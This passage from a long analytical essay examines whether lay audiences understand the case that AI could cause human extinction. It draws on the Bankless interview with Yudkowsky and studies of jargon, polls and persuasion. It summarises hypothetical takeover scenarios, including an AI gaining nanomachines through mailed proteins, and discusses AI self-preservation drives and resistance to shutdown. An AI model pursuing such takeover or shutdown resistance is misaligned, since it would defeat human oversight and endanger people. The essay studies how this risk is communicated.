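The details were only an example. Yudkowsky said that this was the disaster if the AI was as smart as he is, and that a smarter one might think of something better. But people tend to argue with the details of a vivid example. A commenter under the *Full Transcript* objected that even an infinitely smart AI would need data from experiments people have never done, and that getting it would take money and enormous factories that people would probably notice. This objection doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's claim if it applies only to diamond bacteria, but it is much more serious if every way of killing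 everyone needs slow and visible experiments. Listeners couldn't tell from the conversation which was true.

The strawberry example also caused confusion. Yudkowsky wanted a task that involved no subtle moral questions but was hard enough to need a powerful AI, so he chose making a strawberry identical to another down to the cells. His point was that developers couldn't safely give an AI even that task. He explained this by talking about optical microscopes, electron microscopes and primitive nanotechnology, and Adams took the strawberry to be an example of a goal that someone might program in.

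Hoffman's mistake about ChatGPT also began with an analogy. Yudkowsky had asked the hosts to imagine people making nuclear weapons out of laundry detergent. The weapons spit out gold as they get larger, until one is large enough to ignite the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate how large that is. Hoffman had been talking about people leaving their jobs to found ChatGPT startups, so he took ChatGPT to be the detergent and thought all those people using it would set off the explosion. Yudkowsky explained that you could run ChatGPT any number of times, and that the danger came from research labs building more powerful systems. The analogy works once you know that the size of the bomb stands for the power of the AI, which Yudkowsky made clear in response to Hoffman's restatement.

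The last correction in the table was needed because Yudkowsky used the ordinary word "dignity" in his own way. He had said that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI", stop publicizing its work and try to build systems that were easier to align. He thought it would still fail, but with more "dignity". Hoffman concluded that secrecy was the way to survive, and Yudkowsky said "no" four times in a row. By "dignity" he meant doing what you can even though you expect to lose, so he wasn't offering his advice to OpenAI as a way to save anyone.

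### What the follow-up questions revealed

The hosts had a second chance in the follow-up session. By then they had discussed the interview, read listeners' comments and collected questions, which they mostly put to Yudkowsky one at a time.

The listener who doubted that an AI without a body could win had misremembered Yudkowsky's scenario, and wrote that the AI had relied on humans to make a "global, perfect killing virus". The scenario involves microscopic machines, not a virus. Someone mixes proteins that arrive in the mail, and after that the AI has the machines and no longer needs people. The listener had forgotten this stage, which was Yudkowsky's answer to the objection. He explained it again in the session, but neither he nor the hosts pointed out the mistake.

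When Adams asked why an AI wouldn't leave Earth alone, Yudkowsky agreed that it would spare people if it cared about them even a tiny bit. But he thought making it care a tiny bit was no easier than making it care completely. He compared this to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time but still needs all the Windows 11 software.

That is a good reply if developers have to build in concern for people deliberately. It is less convincing if an AI might accidentally pick up a little concern from the human writing it learned from, as members of the show's community hoped when they asked about training data. That little might be enough, even if nobody knew how to program it in.

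Yudkowsky said that people keep cows because cows turn grass into meat and people can't yet design anything better. A superintelligence would be better at designing things than natural selection is, so it would have no such reason to keep people around. But Adams had asked about animals that people mostly ignore, such as ants. A superintelligence might have no use for us and still not bother to kill us, so Yudkowsky only partly answered the question.

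Adams also wondered whether a nearly superintelligent AI could tell people how to solve alignment, and worried that this was "hopelessly naive". Yudkowsky replied that an AI would give the right answer only if it wanted to, and that getting it to want to is the alignment problem. He added that it would be hard to tell whether an AI was lying about alignment, but much easier to check its claims about the strength of sapphire. Adams seems to have assumed that a machine smart enough to know the answer would also be willing to share it, which people who understand the orthogonality thesis wouldn't take for granted.

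Some listeners had rejected the argument without looking at any of its steps. Adams reported that they called it "Doomerism" and said that every generation thinks it is the last and that people had once said the same about nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered with Laplace's rule, which he didn't explain. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule estimates its chance of happening next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nuclear weapons are one case in which the world did not end, so the chance for AI would be (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 1/3. With ten false alarms instead of one, it would be 1/12.

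He argued that people should estimate the danger this way only if they know nothing else about nuclear weapons or AI. Nobody profits from starting a nuclear war, because everyone knows what would follow, whereas AI labs keep making money until a system is too powerful. He was right that past false alarms can't show whether this difference is real. But listeners who couldn't judge the technical claims themselves had little other evidence to use.

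### The hosts' reaction

Adams said in the introduction that he was leaving the episode "shaken". He wanted to refute what he had heard, but admitted, "I don't even know enough to fully disagree". He compared himself to a patient who appreciates a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness. In the episode notes, Bankless wrote that the conversation had sent the hosts into an existential crisis and warned listeners that "there's no going back". The hosts usually keep their discussion after each interview for paying subscribers, but Bankless released this one to everybody, writing in *DEBRIEF* (2023) that "the fate of humanity might depend on it."

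Hoffman had heard the same explanations and was much calmer. He said he was the sort of person who thinks "whatever, okay" and gets on with his life. A member of the show's community suggested that Adams took it harder because he has children. In the follow-up session, Adams attributed his reaction to hearing the full story for the first time, Yudkowsky's sincerity and his own sense that these things were approaching. None of these reasons depended on his understanding why an AI would want his atoms, and earlier in the same session he was still asking why the AI couldn't just leave.

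Concern about AI can rise after very little explanation. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (2024) describes a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people each read one short story about a danger such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. Every story made readers more concerned. These dangers are much smaller than extinction, but the result suggests that a listener can be frightened without having followed a long argument.

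Adams asked Yudkowsky who could give a second opinion, and Yudkowsky named several people, including Christiano and Robin Hanson. On 17 April 2023 the hosts released an interview with Hanson, Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023), and called it a sequel. Bankless lists "Eliezer's Assumption" and a comparison of the two men's arguments among its topics. Adams hadn't known enough to disagree with Yudkowsky in February, but Hanson could tell the hosts which assumption to question.

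## Are technical terms the barrier? Experiments with lay readers

The transcript of the *Bankless* interview can't show how many listeners the specialist words confused, because there is no version without those words to compare it with. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for other subjects by giving people the same information with and without technical terms. The terms usually make a text feel harder to read, but their effects on what people believe are smaller and less consistent. Familiar words with special meanings can mislead people more than words they have never seen.

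### Robots, jargon and definitions

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, recruited 650 American adults online and analysed the answers of 640. Each person read three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read versions that used everyday words instead. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020) gives an example. In the technical version, the surgical robot works because of "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction". In the plain version, programming makes its movements "more precise and less shaky".

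Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy a text or speech feels to take in. On a seven-point scale, readers of the technical versions rated ease of reading 4.57 on average, and readers of the plain versions rated it 5.27. The thirty changed terms accounted for about 11% of the variation in these ratings, which is a lot for a change of that size.

People who found the reading harder also resisted the message more, agreeing with statements such as "The scientific messages were not very credible". People who resisted more saw the technologies as more dangerous. Bullock and colleagues treat this as a chain and multiply the links:

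- Plain wording made reading easier by 0.73 points (a slightly different estimate from the simple gap of 0.70).
- Each extra point of ease went with 0.30 points less resistance.
- Each point less resistance went with 0.51 points less perceived risk.

Jargon made the technologies seem an estimated 0.11 points more dangerous on a seven-point scale (0.73 × 0.30 × 0.51 ≈ 0.11).

Only the first link is secure, because the researchers randomized the wording but not the resistance. Someone who already distrusted self-driving cars might have resisted any text about them. The order of the questions also weakens the case for the chain, because people rated the risk after each paragraph but answered the questions about resistance only at the end. Bullock and colleagues say they can't be sure these later links are causal.

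Half of the participants could see a definition by moving the mouse over an underlined term, but this made no detectable difference to how easy the reading felt. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) reports the same result, but it describes the same 650 people, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. It also reports that jargon left readers less interested in science and less confident that they understood it. Hillary Shulman thinks that difficult words signal to people "that they don't belong", and that a definition comes too late to change this.

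Yudkowsky may still have had reason to define "gradient descent", because the experiment measured how people felt about the reading, not what they understood. Some readers may never have moved the mouse to a definition, whereas a guest who explains a term aloud explains it to everyone listening. A definition may also leave a listener just as uncomfortable but let them follow the next step.

### Urgent and less urgent warnings

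Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, tested messages about danger rather than a paragraph about surgical robots. Their 393 participants took part between 24 March and 4 April 2020, when most American states were in the early stages of lockdown. Each person read about COVID-19, flood risk or how the federal government handles emergencies. The main passage had either 20 technical terms or plain substitutes.

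Jargon made the policy text feel harder by 0.74 points and the flood text by 0.47, but it had no detectable effect on the COVID-19 text. Shulman and Bullock's explanation is that people will work through difficult language when they badly want the information. They also mention that constant news coverage may have already made the COVID-19 terms familiar.

A warning of human extinction is more urgent than any of these if it is true, but newcomers don't yet believe it and have to follow the argument to see why it is urgent. In March 2020 people could see closed shops and schools before they read about the virus. Nothing similar prepares a podcast listener for the claim that AI will kill everyone, so most newcomers are probably more like the people who read about floods. Someone who is already frightened, as Adams was by the end of his interview, may be more like the people who read about COVID-19.

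Urgency may offset the effects of jargon only for a while. Riggs, Bullock and Shulman (2021), in *The Interplay of Jargon, Motivation, and Fatigue While Processing COVID-19 Crisis Communication*, repeated the experiment three times during the pandemic, with 1,830 people in total. At first jargon did not affect how people judged the COVID-19 message, but it mattered more in later rounds. They suggest that people had become less willing to make the effort. AI doom proponents have been giving their warning for many years, so their listeners may also have become less willing.

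### Does jargon make AI sound more dangerous?

Jargon slightly raised the perceived risk of robots and self-driving cars, but the experiment on warnings gives a reason to doubt that it would help an AI doom proponent. In that experiment, harder reading went with a lower rating of the danger to society, by 0.14 points for the policy text and 0.08 for the flood text, though the flood figure could be due to chance. This makes sense if difficulty turns people against whatever they are reading, since they may then trust a new machine less when reading a description of it, but worry less when reading a warning. The results are mixed, however, because harder reading about emergency policy also went with a higher rating of the danger to the reader personally.

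These figures count only the effect jargon had by making the text feel harder to read. Shulman and Bullock's results also include jargon's other effects, which worked in the opposite direction. Among people who found the text equally easy to read, those who had read jargon rated the message 0.35 points more credible. The table shows the sum of the two effects.

| Topic | Credibility lost or gained through ease of reading | Credibility gained in other ways | Sum |
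|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +0.05 | +0.35 | +0.40 |
| Flood risk | −0.16 | +0.35 | +0.19 |
| Emergency policy | −0.22 | +0.35 | +0.13 |

The sums are rough, partly because the statistical model assumes the gain was the same for all three topics. The same addition for danger to society gives increases of 0.19 to 0.35 points. Shulman and Bullock advise speakers to avoid jargon outside a crisis, and they have good evidence that it makes reading harder. But on these sums, jargon did not make the warnings less believable overall. Technical language may have made the writer sound like an expert.

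### Jargon as a cover for missing steps

Sounding like an expert has both benefits and drawbacks when the explanation is incomplete. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One experiment used circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. To learn why some candy gives off sparks when crushed, some participants read that because the candy is crushed, "this can result in visible light". Others read a version that also mentioned colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves".

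Extra jargon of this kind raised people's satisfaction with circular explanations from 2.81 to 3.49, although they found the explanations no easier to understand. Even invented words such as "dryholysis" raised satisfaction. When an explanation already set out every step, added jargon did not raise satisfaction, and jargon that replaced plain words lowered it by 0.39 points. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people can see the gap in a circular explanation, but assume that an authoritative word they don't know must fill it.

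"An AI would resist being switched off because of instrumental convergence" could work the same way on someone who doesn't know the term. The sentence names the tendency to resist but leaves out the reason, which is that a machine can't finish its task once it is off. "An AI would resist because AIs tend to resist" has the same gap, but it would satisfy nobody. This supports the critics who think plain words expose weaknesses, although the gap may be only in the sentence, not in the argument.

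Cruz and Lombrozo also found that the advantage of jargon shrank by 0.41 points after people tried to answer a follow-up question that a circular explanation could not help them answer. Asking people to write their own explanation had a similar effect. Adams's "dumb" questions and the hosts' attempts to restate what they had heard may have helped *Bankless* listeners in the same way.

### The case against simple texts

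Plain language could also mislead people. Lay people tend to trust a claim, and their own judgment of it, more when it is easy to read, which is called the easiness effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment with short texts about medical claims. When familiar words replaced the technical terms, readers agreed more with the claims, felt surer of their judgment and were less inclined to consult an expert. The medical questions were as difficult as before, so the extra confidence was unjustified. In other studies, telling people that a claim was disputed or that a subject was complex weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

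Scharrer and colleagues then tested 43 students at German universities who firmly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each read four texts. Two named a human cause, such as methane emissions, and two named a natural one, such as changes in the sun's activity.

When the claim fitted their beliefs, students trusted their own judgment more after reading an easy text than a difficult one (4.56 against 3.51 out of 7) and wanted an expert less (3.88 against 4.86). When the claim contradicted their beliefs, both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Scharrer and colleagues conclude that easy language affects how people judge a claim only when it fits what they already think. If so, a simple text would be unlikely to make people who think AI is harmless too confident in judging the claim that it will kill everyone.

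The students' agreement before and after reading tells a less clear story:

| Claim and text | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits beliefs, easy | 5.58 | 5.63 | +0.05 |
| Fits beliefs, difficult | 5.30 | 4.79 | −0.51 |
| Contradicts beliefs, easy | 2.63 | 3.16 | +0.53 |
| Contradicts beliefs, difficult | 2.88 | 2.95 | +0.07 |

When students already believed a claim, the easy text hardly changed their agreement with it, while the difficult text lowered it. Easy texts were about half a point more persuasive than difficult ones, whether or not the claim fitted the students' beliefs. With so few students, the evidence that prior beliefs control how persuasive easy language is remains weak. The evidence that prior beliefs matter is stronger for the students' confidence and their wish for an expert.

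*A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), by psychologists in Cologne, reports the same effect for short animated videos about research. A video shown beforehand to counteract it didn't help.

But Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, did not find this harm in a much larger group. In their online survey, 1,192 people read a text with more or less jargon. Avoiding jargon did not make readers overconfident or make the author seem less expert, two of the bad effects that earlier work had led the researchers to expect. It also made the author seem more honest and better intentioned. Since the researchers didn't copy an earlier experiment exactly, differences between the texts could explain the conflicting results.

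Someone explaining extinction risk therefore has little reason to keep difficult words just to prevent overconfidence in the audience. The risk of overconfidence is greater with a slogan. A person who easily understands "AI is grown, not built" may feel ready to judge the whole argument, and could dismiss it as confidently as accept it. Adding that experts disagree would probably reduce this overconfidence a little.

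### Familiar words with special meanings

Some jargon is easy to read. In an essay published by New Hampshire Public Radio, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who later co-wrote the study of circular explanations, argues that hidden jargon is the most dangerous kind because nobody notices it. A "significant" result in statistics, for example, may be far too small to matter. The expert and the listener may both wrongly believe that the listener understood. Lombrozo uses "double-masked jargon" for words that even the expert doesn't recognize as technical, such as "cause". To an experimenter it means that changing one thing changes another, but people who say that a drunk driver caused an accident are also blaming the driver.

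Doctors use many such words. In *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair about medical phrases, some with rare words and others with familiar ones.

| What the doctor says | What it means | Share who understood |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening results are negative | The test found no cancer | 96% |
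| Your tumor is progressing | The cancer is getting worse | 79% |
| Your nodes are positive | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| Neuro exam is grossly intact | The nervous system seems generally fine | 41% |
| The X-ray findings were quite impressive | Usually bad news | 21% |
| Have you been febrile? | Have you had a fever? | 9% |
| An occult infection | A hidden infection | 2% |

For the X-ray and the neurological exam, people only had to say whether the news was good or bad, or that they were unsure. Guessing between good and bad would give the right answer half the time, and people did much worse than that with "impressive". A familiar word can mislead people instead of just leaving them guessing, as an unknown word does. "Febrile" and "occult" were harder because people had to write the meaning themselves, but more people thought an occult infection had something to do with a curse than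 knew it was a hidden one.

Short, common words don't guarantee understanding either. Only 11% understood the abbreviation "NPO", which tells a patient not to eat or drink. "Nothing by mouth" raised this to 75%. The rest presumably didn't understand it because people don't use the phrase in everyday conversation. Gotlieb and colleagues suggest telling patients not to eat or drink anything.

No similar survey seems to exist for the everyday words in the extinction argument. "Alignment", "values" and "wants" are good candidates for one.

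| Word | What a newcomer may hear | What an AI doom proponent means | A plainer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The AI is polite and follows instructions, or shares our politics | The AI pursues what its makers or users intend | Whether it is trying to do what we meant |
| Values | Moral principles | Whatever the AI's choices work toward, even counting grains of sand | What it is trying to bring about |
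| Wants | Feels a desire | Keeps acting to bring something about, with or without feelings | Keeps working toward |

Klein judged whether current AI systems are aligned by how they usually behave, while Yudkowsky judged it by what they would pursue if they had much more power. Two people could argue for a long time about whether a chatbot is "aligned" before noticing that they were asking different questions.

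The word "values" makes an AI that pursues something useless sound like a person with unusual ethics. A listener may then expect to reason with it, or wonder why its values should count for less than ours.

The word "wants" probably hides a misunderstanding from both speaker and listener. A speaker who has spent years discussing chess programs that "want" to win may no longer notice that they use the word without implying feelings. A listener who replies that machines don't want anything is right in the everyday sense. A plainer phrase, such as "keeps working toward," removes that confusion, but people can still reasonably doubt that a trained AI will keep working toward anything for long.

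### Why a word counter misses "pivotal act"

The De-Jargonizer, the word-counting program that Rakedzon and colleagues built, looks up each word separately. Besides jargon, it picks out mid-frequency words, which appear between 50 and 1,000 times in its collection of BBC text, and it treats anything more frequent as common. The program then gives the whole text a score:

score = 100 − ½ × (percentage of mid-frequency words) − (percentage of jargon words)

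"The first lab would have to perform a pivotal act" and "A robot without corrigibility would not let us stop it" each have ten words. If "pivotal" is mid-frequency and the other words in the first sentence are common, that sentence scores 100 − ½ × 10 = 95. If "corrigibility" is the only uncommon word in the second, that sentence scores 90.

The program would therefore rate the sentence about the pivotal act as easier. But the other sentence nearly explains its difficult word, while nothing in "pivotal act" indicates that the lab might have to stop everyone else in the world from building an AI. The program never processes "pivotal" and "act" together, so it can't detect that the phrase has its own meaning.

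Rakedzon and colleagues acknowledge that their program misses technical meanings of familiar words. It classed "fatigue" as mid-frequency in a text where it had its engineering meaning, the weakening of a material under repeated stress. They suggest adding a list of words that mean different things to experts and the public. The program would then catch "alignment" if somebody listed it, but people are unlikely to list a word they don't realize is technical.

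### Human-like words and doomsday articles

The experiment closest to the wording of the extinction argument, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), tested language that makes AI sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues recruited Americans online between January and May 2026, with a final sample of 815. Most of them read excerpts from three neutral articles, either about large language models or about the systems that recommend videos and products. Some versions said nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

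Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. With both subjects combined, the evidence favored little or no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was unclear on the other. For language models alone, the evidence was too weak to tell whether the wording had an effect on some measures, including the one about losing control.

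Another 97 people, in the condition Hou and colleagues call "Doomsday," read unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers. One passage warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, these readers saw AI's effect on society as less positive. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit a change than no change, was over 147,000. The readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

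The articles' content therefore seems to matter more than whether they described AI in human terms. But the doomsday articles did not clearly change people's answers about losing control of AI, the question closest to Yudkowsky's argument. One of the statements was that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The articles could make people gloomier about AI without convincing them of this.

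The results on control and safety testing are also less certain than the result on society, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions on those two subjects before and after the reading. Some of the change, or lack of it, could be due to the difference in questions.

This experiment is only partly relevant to "wants". It shows that such words don't quickly change people's opinions of AI, but it doesn't show whether readers think the words mean that a machine has feelings. Someone could misunderstand "wants" and still give the same answers about safety testing as before.

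### Short texts and long interviews

In most of these experiments, people read a few paragraphs alone and answered questions immediately. A podcast listener may hear a term only once, can't easily go back, and may be driving. But a host can ask what a word means, and the guest may use it often enough for listeners to work it out.

Whether people read or hear a phrase may not matter much. Gotlieb and colleagues gave about half of their participants recordings by a voice actor, and understanding differed between listeners and readers for only two of the phrases. Dayton and Dragojevic also studied listeners, to test whether a speaker's accent changes the effect of jargon (*Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication*, 2024). But hearing one person describe science is still very different from following two people through an argument for several hours.

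No published experiment seems to have tested "orthogonality", "instrumental convergence", "corrigibility" or "pivotal act" on lay people, either against plain versions or with and without the missing background. Experiments that change only the wording can't show what happens when a speaker leaves out a step. Hou and colleagues also excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine answers right on a reading test, so their results leave out people like the podcast listeners who misunderstand what they hear but keep listening and form an opinion anyway.

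## Does understanding the argument lead people to accept it?

People can misunderstand an argument and still agree with it. Ryan Sean Adams left his interview with Yudkowsky shaken, but later he still asked why an AI wouldn't just leave Earth. Other people understand the argument and reject it, as Geoffrey Irving rejects a central part of Yudkowsky's. We can therefore infer little about whether listeners understood an argument from whether they agree with it. AI doom proponents who try to explain themselves better usually hope that people who follow the argument will accept its conclusion. Two recent studies, one of AI experts and one of an audience at Harvard, seem relevant to whether this happens, but they suggest different answers.

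### What AI experts know and believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published papers or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated how well they knew several concepts, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, compared with 33% for the alignment problem and 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

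According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't match the table. The body of the paper shows that 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The 63% in the table is the better figure, though it combines people who had never heard of the term with people who had heard of it but knew nothing more.

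Experts who knew less about instrumental convergence also tended to be less worried. Field reports a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with the concept and agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. In the paper's conclusion, Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

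Field suggests that some skeptics may be unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises. If so, learning about instrumental convergence would make them more worried. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and concern. A small group of professional AI safety researchers who know the field's vocabulary and share its concerns would also produce it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

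A made-up example shows how much such a group could affect the results. About ten of the 111 experts were safety researchers. Suppose all ten know instrumental convergence well and none of them thinks people overstate the risks. Suppose also that 47% of the other 101 think so, whether or not they know the concept. These assumptions fit the survey's overall results, in which 23 people knew the concept well or fairly well and 43% thought the risks overstated. About a quarter of those 23 would then call the risks overstated, compared with 47% of everyone else. The ten safety researchers would account for this gap of about 20 points, even though learning the concept had changed nobody's mind.

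Some of the experts' other answers also make unfamiliarity a less convincing explanation. Although most of them barely knew the term, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Academics and safety researchers differed only slightly on this, averaging 3.35 and 3.71 on a five-point scale of agreement. They differed much more on whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", where academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Many academics may accept that an AI would try to survive but doubt that it would succeed, which is an objection to step 5 of MIRI's argument. However, agreeing that AIs will develop these drives doesn't prove that the experts know the reasoning behind the claim, because someone could also agree in the mistaken belief that a machine would have an instinct to survive.

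One expert wrote that large language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Instrumental convergence applies only to systems with goals, so explaining the concept wouldn't answer this objection.

Field also ran a small experiment on whether reading persuades experts. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. One was the AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, and another was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved only slightly, and by similar amounts whichever passage people had read. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Field asked participants whether they found the passage convincing but didn't ask them what it had said.

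### An hour at Harvard

Newcomers changed their minds more readily at a public event. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares compared the answers of 89 people who took a survey before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

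The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies go ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
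| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about it before.)

The averages are less precise than they look because people chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. Nine of the 15 people with little exposure moved up. If each moved up one range near the middle of the scale, a jump of 20 points, and the other six didn't move, the group's average would rise by 12 points (9 × 20 ÷ 15).

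The result for experts depends on the two who changed their minds, both of whom went down. If experts who change their minds are equally likely to go either way, two such people will both go down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate a counterargument, such as Kestin's point that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. The other eight experts may not have changed their minds because they had already heard the arguments.

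There are several reasons to be careful with the newcomers' result too. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and its median estimate was already in the 40–60% range. AI researchers gave a median of 5% when they answered a similar question in 2023, though that question didn't include the assumption about unimpeded companies. At Harvard, no comparison group answered the survey twice without hearing the talk in between. The answers were anonymous, but some people may have given the one they thought the speaker wanted. The researchers asked about earlier exposure only after the event, when the talk might have changed how much people thought they had known.

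Above all, nobody tested what the audience had understood. People with little exposure became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, those whose estimates rose also tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign of greater clarity. They may be right, but the experiments on easy texts found that people can gain confidence without good reason. Someone could leave the hall more confident that AI will kill everyone but still misunderstand the argument, for example by thinking that AI will do so because it hates us.

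In Field's study, the experts least familiar with the subject were the least worried. At Harvard, exposure didn't predict people's estimates before the talk, and afterward the people with more exposure gave lower estimates than the newcomers. The difference could come from how each study found its participants. Newcomers who weren't worried had little reason to come to the talk, whereas Field emailed AI researchers whether or not they cared about the subject.

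The event lasted about an hour, shorter than Yudkowsky's interview on EconTalk. If the newcomers really did change their opinions, an hour can be enough to do that, even if people need much longer to follow the reasoning.

More time doesn't always lead people to agree, either. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a project in which people who disagreed about AI worked through each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, reports that it had 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly people with outstanding forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. Hearing the other side at length changed their estimates only a little. The participants had plenty of time and no difficulty with technical language, so missing background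 is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

### Worry without the argument

By late 2026 most Americans were worried about AI, and few of them can have listened to Yudkowsky for several hours. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of representative samples and finds more negative than positive views in every one. It also cites a September poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival".

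Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a reasonable reading, but people can be concerned about a danger they think is remote, and milder wording attracts more agreement. When The Argument asked voters whether AI was likely to cause extinction, 27% said yes (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The question reported in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covered any technology, not just AI.

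| Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | They are concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The public often worries more about people misusing AI than about AI causing harm on its own, which is the danger MIRI's argument addresses. In the September poll, reported in full in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone who mainly fears criminals or governments armed with AI may be as worried as Yudkowsky without having heard of instrumental convergence, and might think it's enough to keep AI away from the wrong people.

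Believing the conclusion doesn't necessarily make it a priority either. In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it off their list. That is nearly everyone who thought extinction was likely. Perhaps they think nothing can be done, or didn't mean "likely" very seriously. They may also believe it without knowing any of the reasons, which would make the belief easy to set aside.

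### Tests of what persuades people

Researchers who test messages about AI risk usually measure whether the messages appeal to people or change their opinions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked which was most and which was least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers, who work for campaigning and policy groups, attribute the poor result for existential risk partly to people's reluctance to think about death. But messages this short can't explain why AI would kill anyone, so those about existential risk may have done badly because they gave no reasons. The method also measures only relative appeal. People may take extinction seriously and still find a message about their children more compelling.

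Katja Grace and Nathan Young came closer to measuring comprehension when they polled about 570 Americans on their summaries of arguments for AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that they asked, "Do you understand this argument?" The answers show whether people think they understand, but someone who has misunderstood can sincerely answer yes.

In the main poll reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 20% of people raised their estimate of the danger after reading an argument, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. Grace and Young included a dummy argument, which they presented as a reason why AI might threaten humanity but which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling. They may not have noticed that it gave no reason to expect a threat. A commenter on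 the LessWrong copy suggested instead that it was a good argument that AI would contribute to music, and that people may have rated it as that.

An appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. This seems surprising, since Leticia García Martínez relies on a list of experts when she briefs lawmakers. A commenter noticed that the summary gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. The median participant's initial estimate was 11%, so the experts may have sounded reassuring.

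In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. People may have weighed both sides or just noticed that there were objections, and it is hard to tell which without a test of comprehension.

Hou and colleagues did include such a test in their experiment on human-like language. After each article, people answered three multiple-choice questions and could not look back at the text. Those who read the doomsday articles had to say what "goal drift" meant and pick out ways an AI might seek power. The right answer to the power question listed hacking, gaining resources, influencing politics and controlling infrastructure, while one of the wrong answers was about making art and writing essays. A reader could answer this correctly without understanding why an AI would seek power. Of the 100 people who read these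 articles, 97 passed.

Hou and colleagues used the scores only to screen out careless readers, so the results can't show whether people who understood more changed their minds more. In published tests of messages about AI risk, no researchers seem to have asked people to restate the extinction argument and then compared the quality of their restatements with their beliefs.

### An experiment that could separate the two

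Researchers could run such a test with recordings of one interview. The same host and guest would record a half-hour conversation in three versions:

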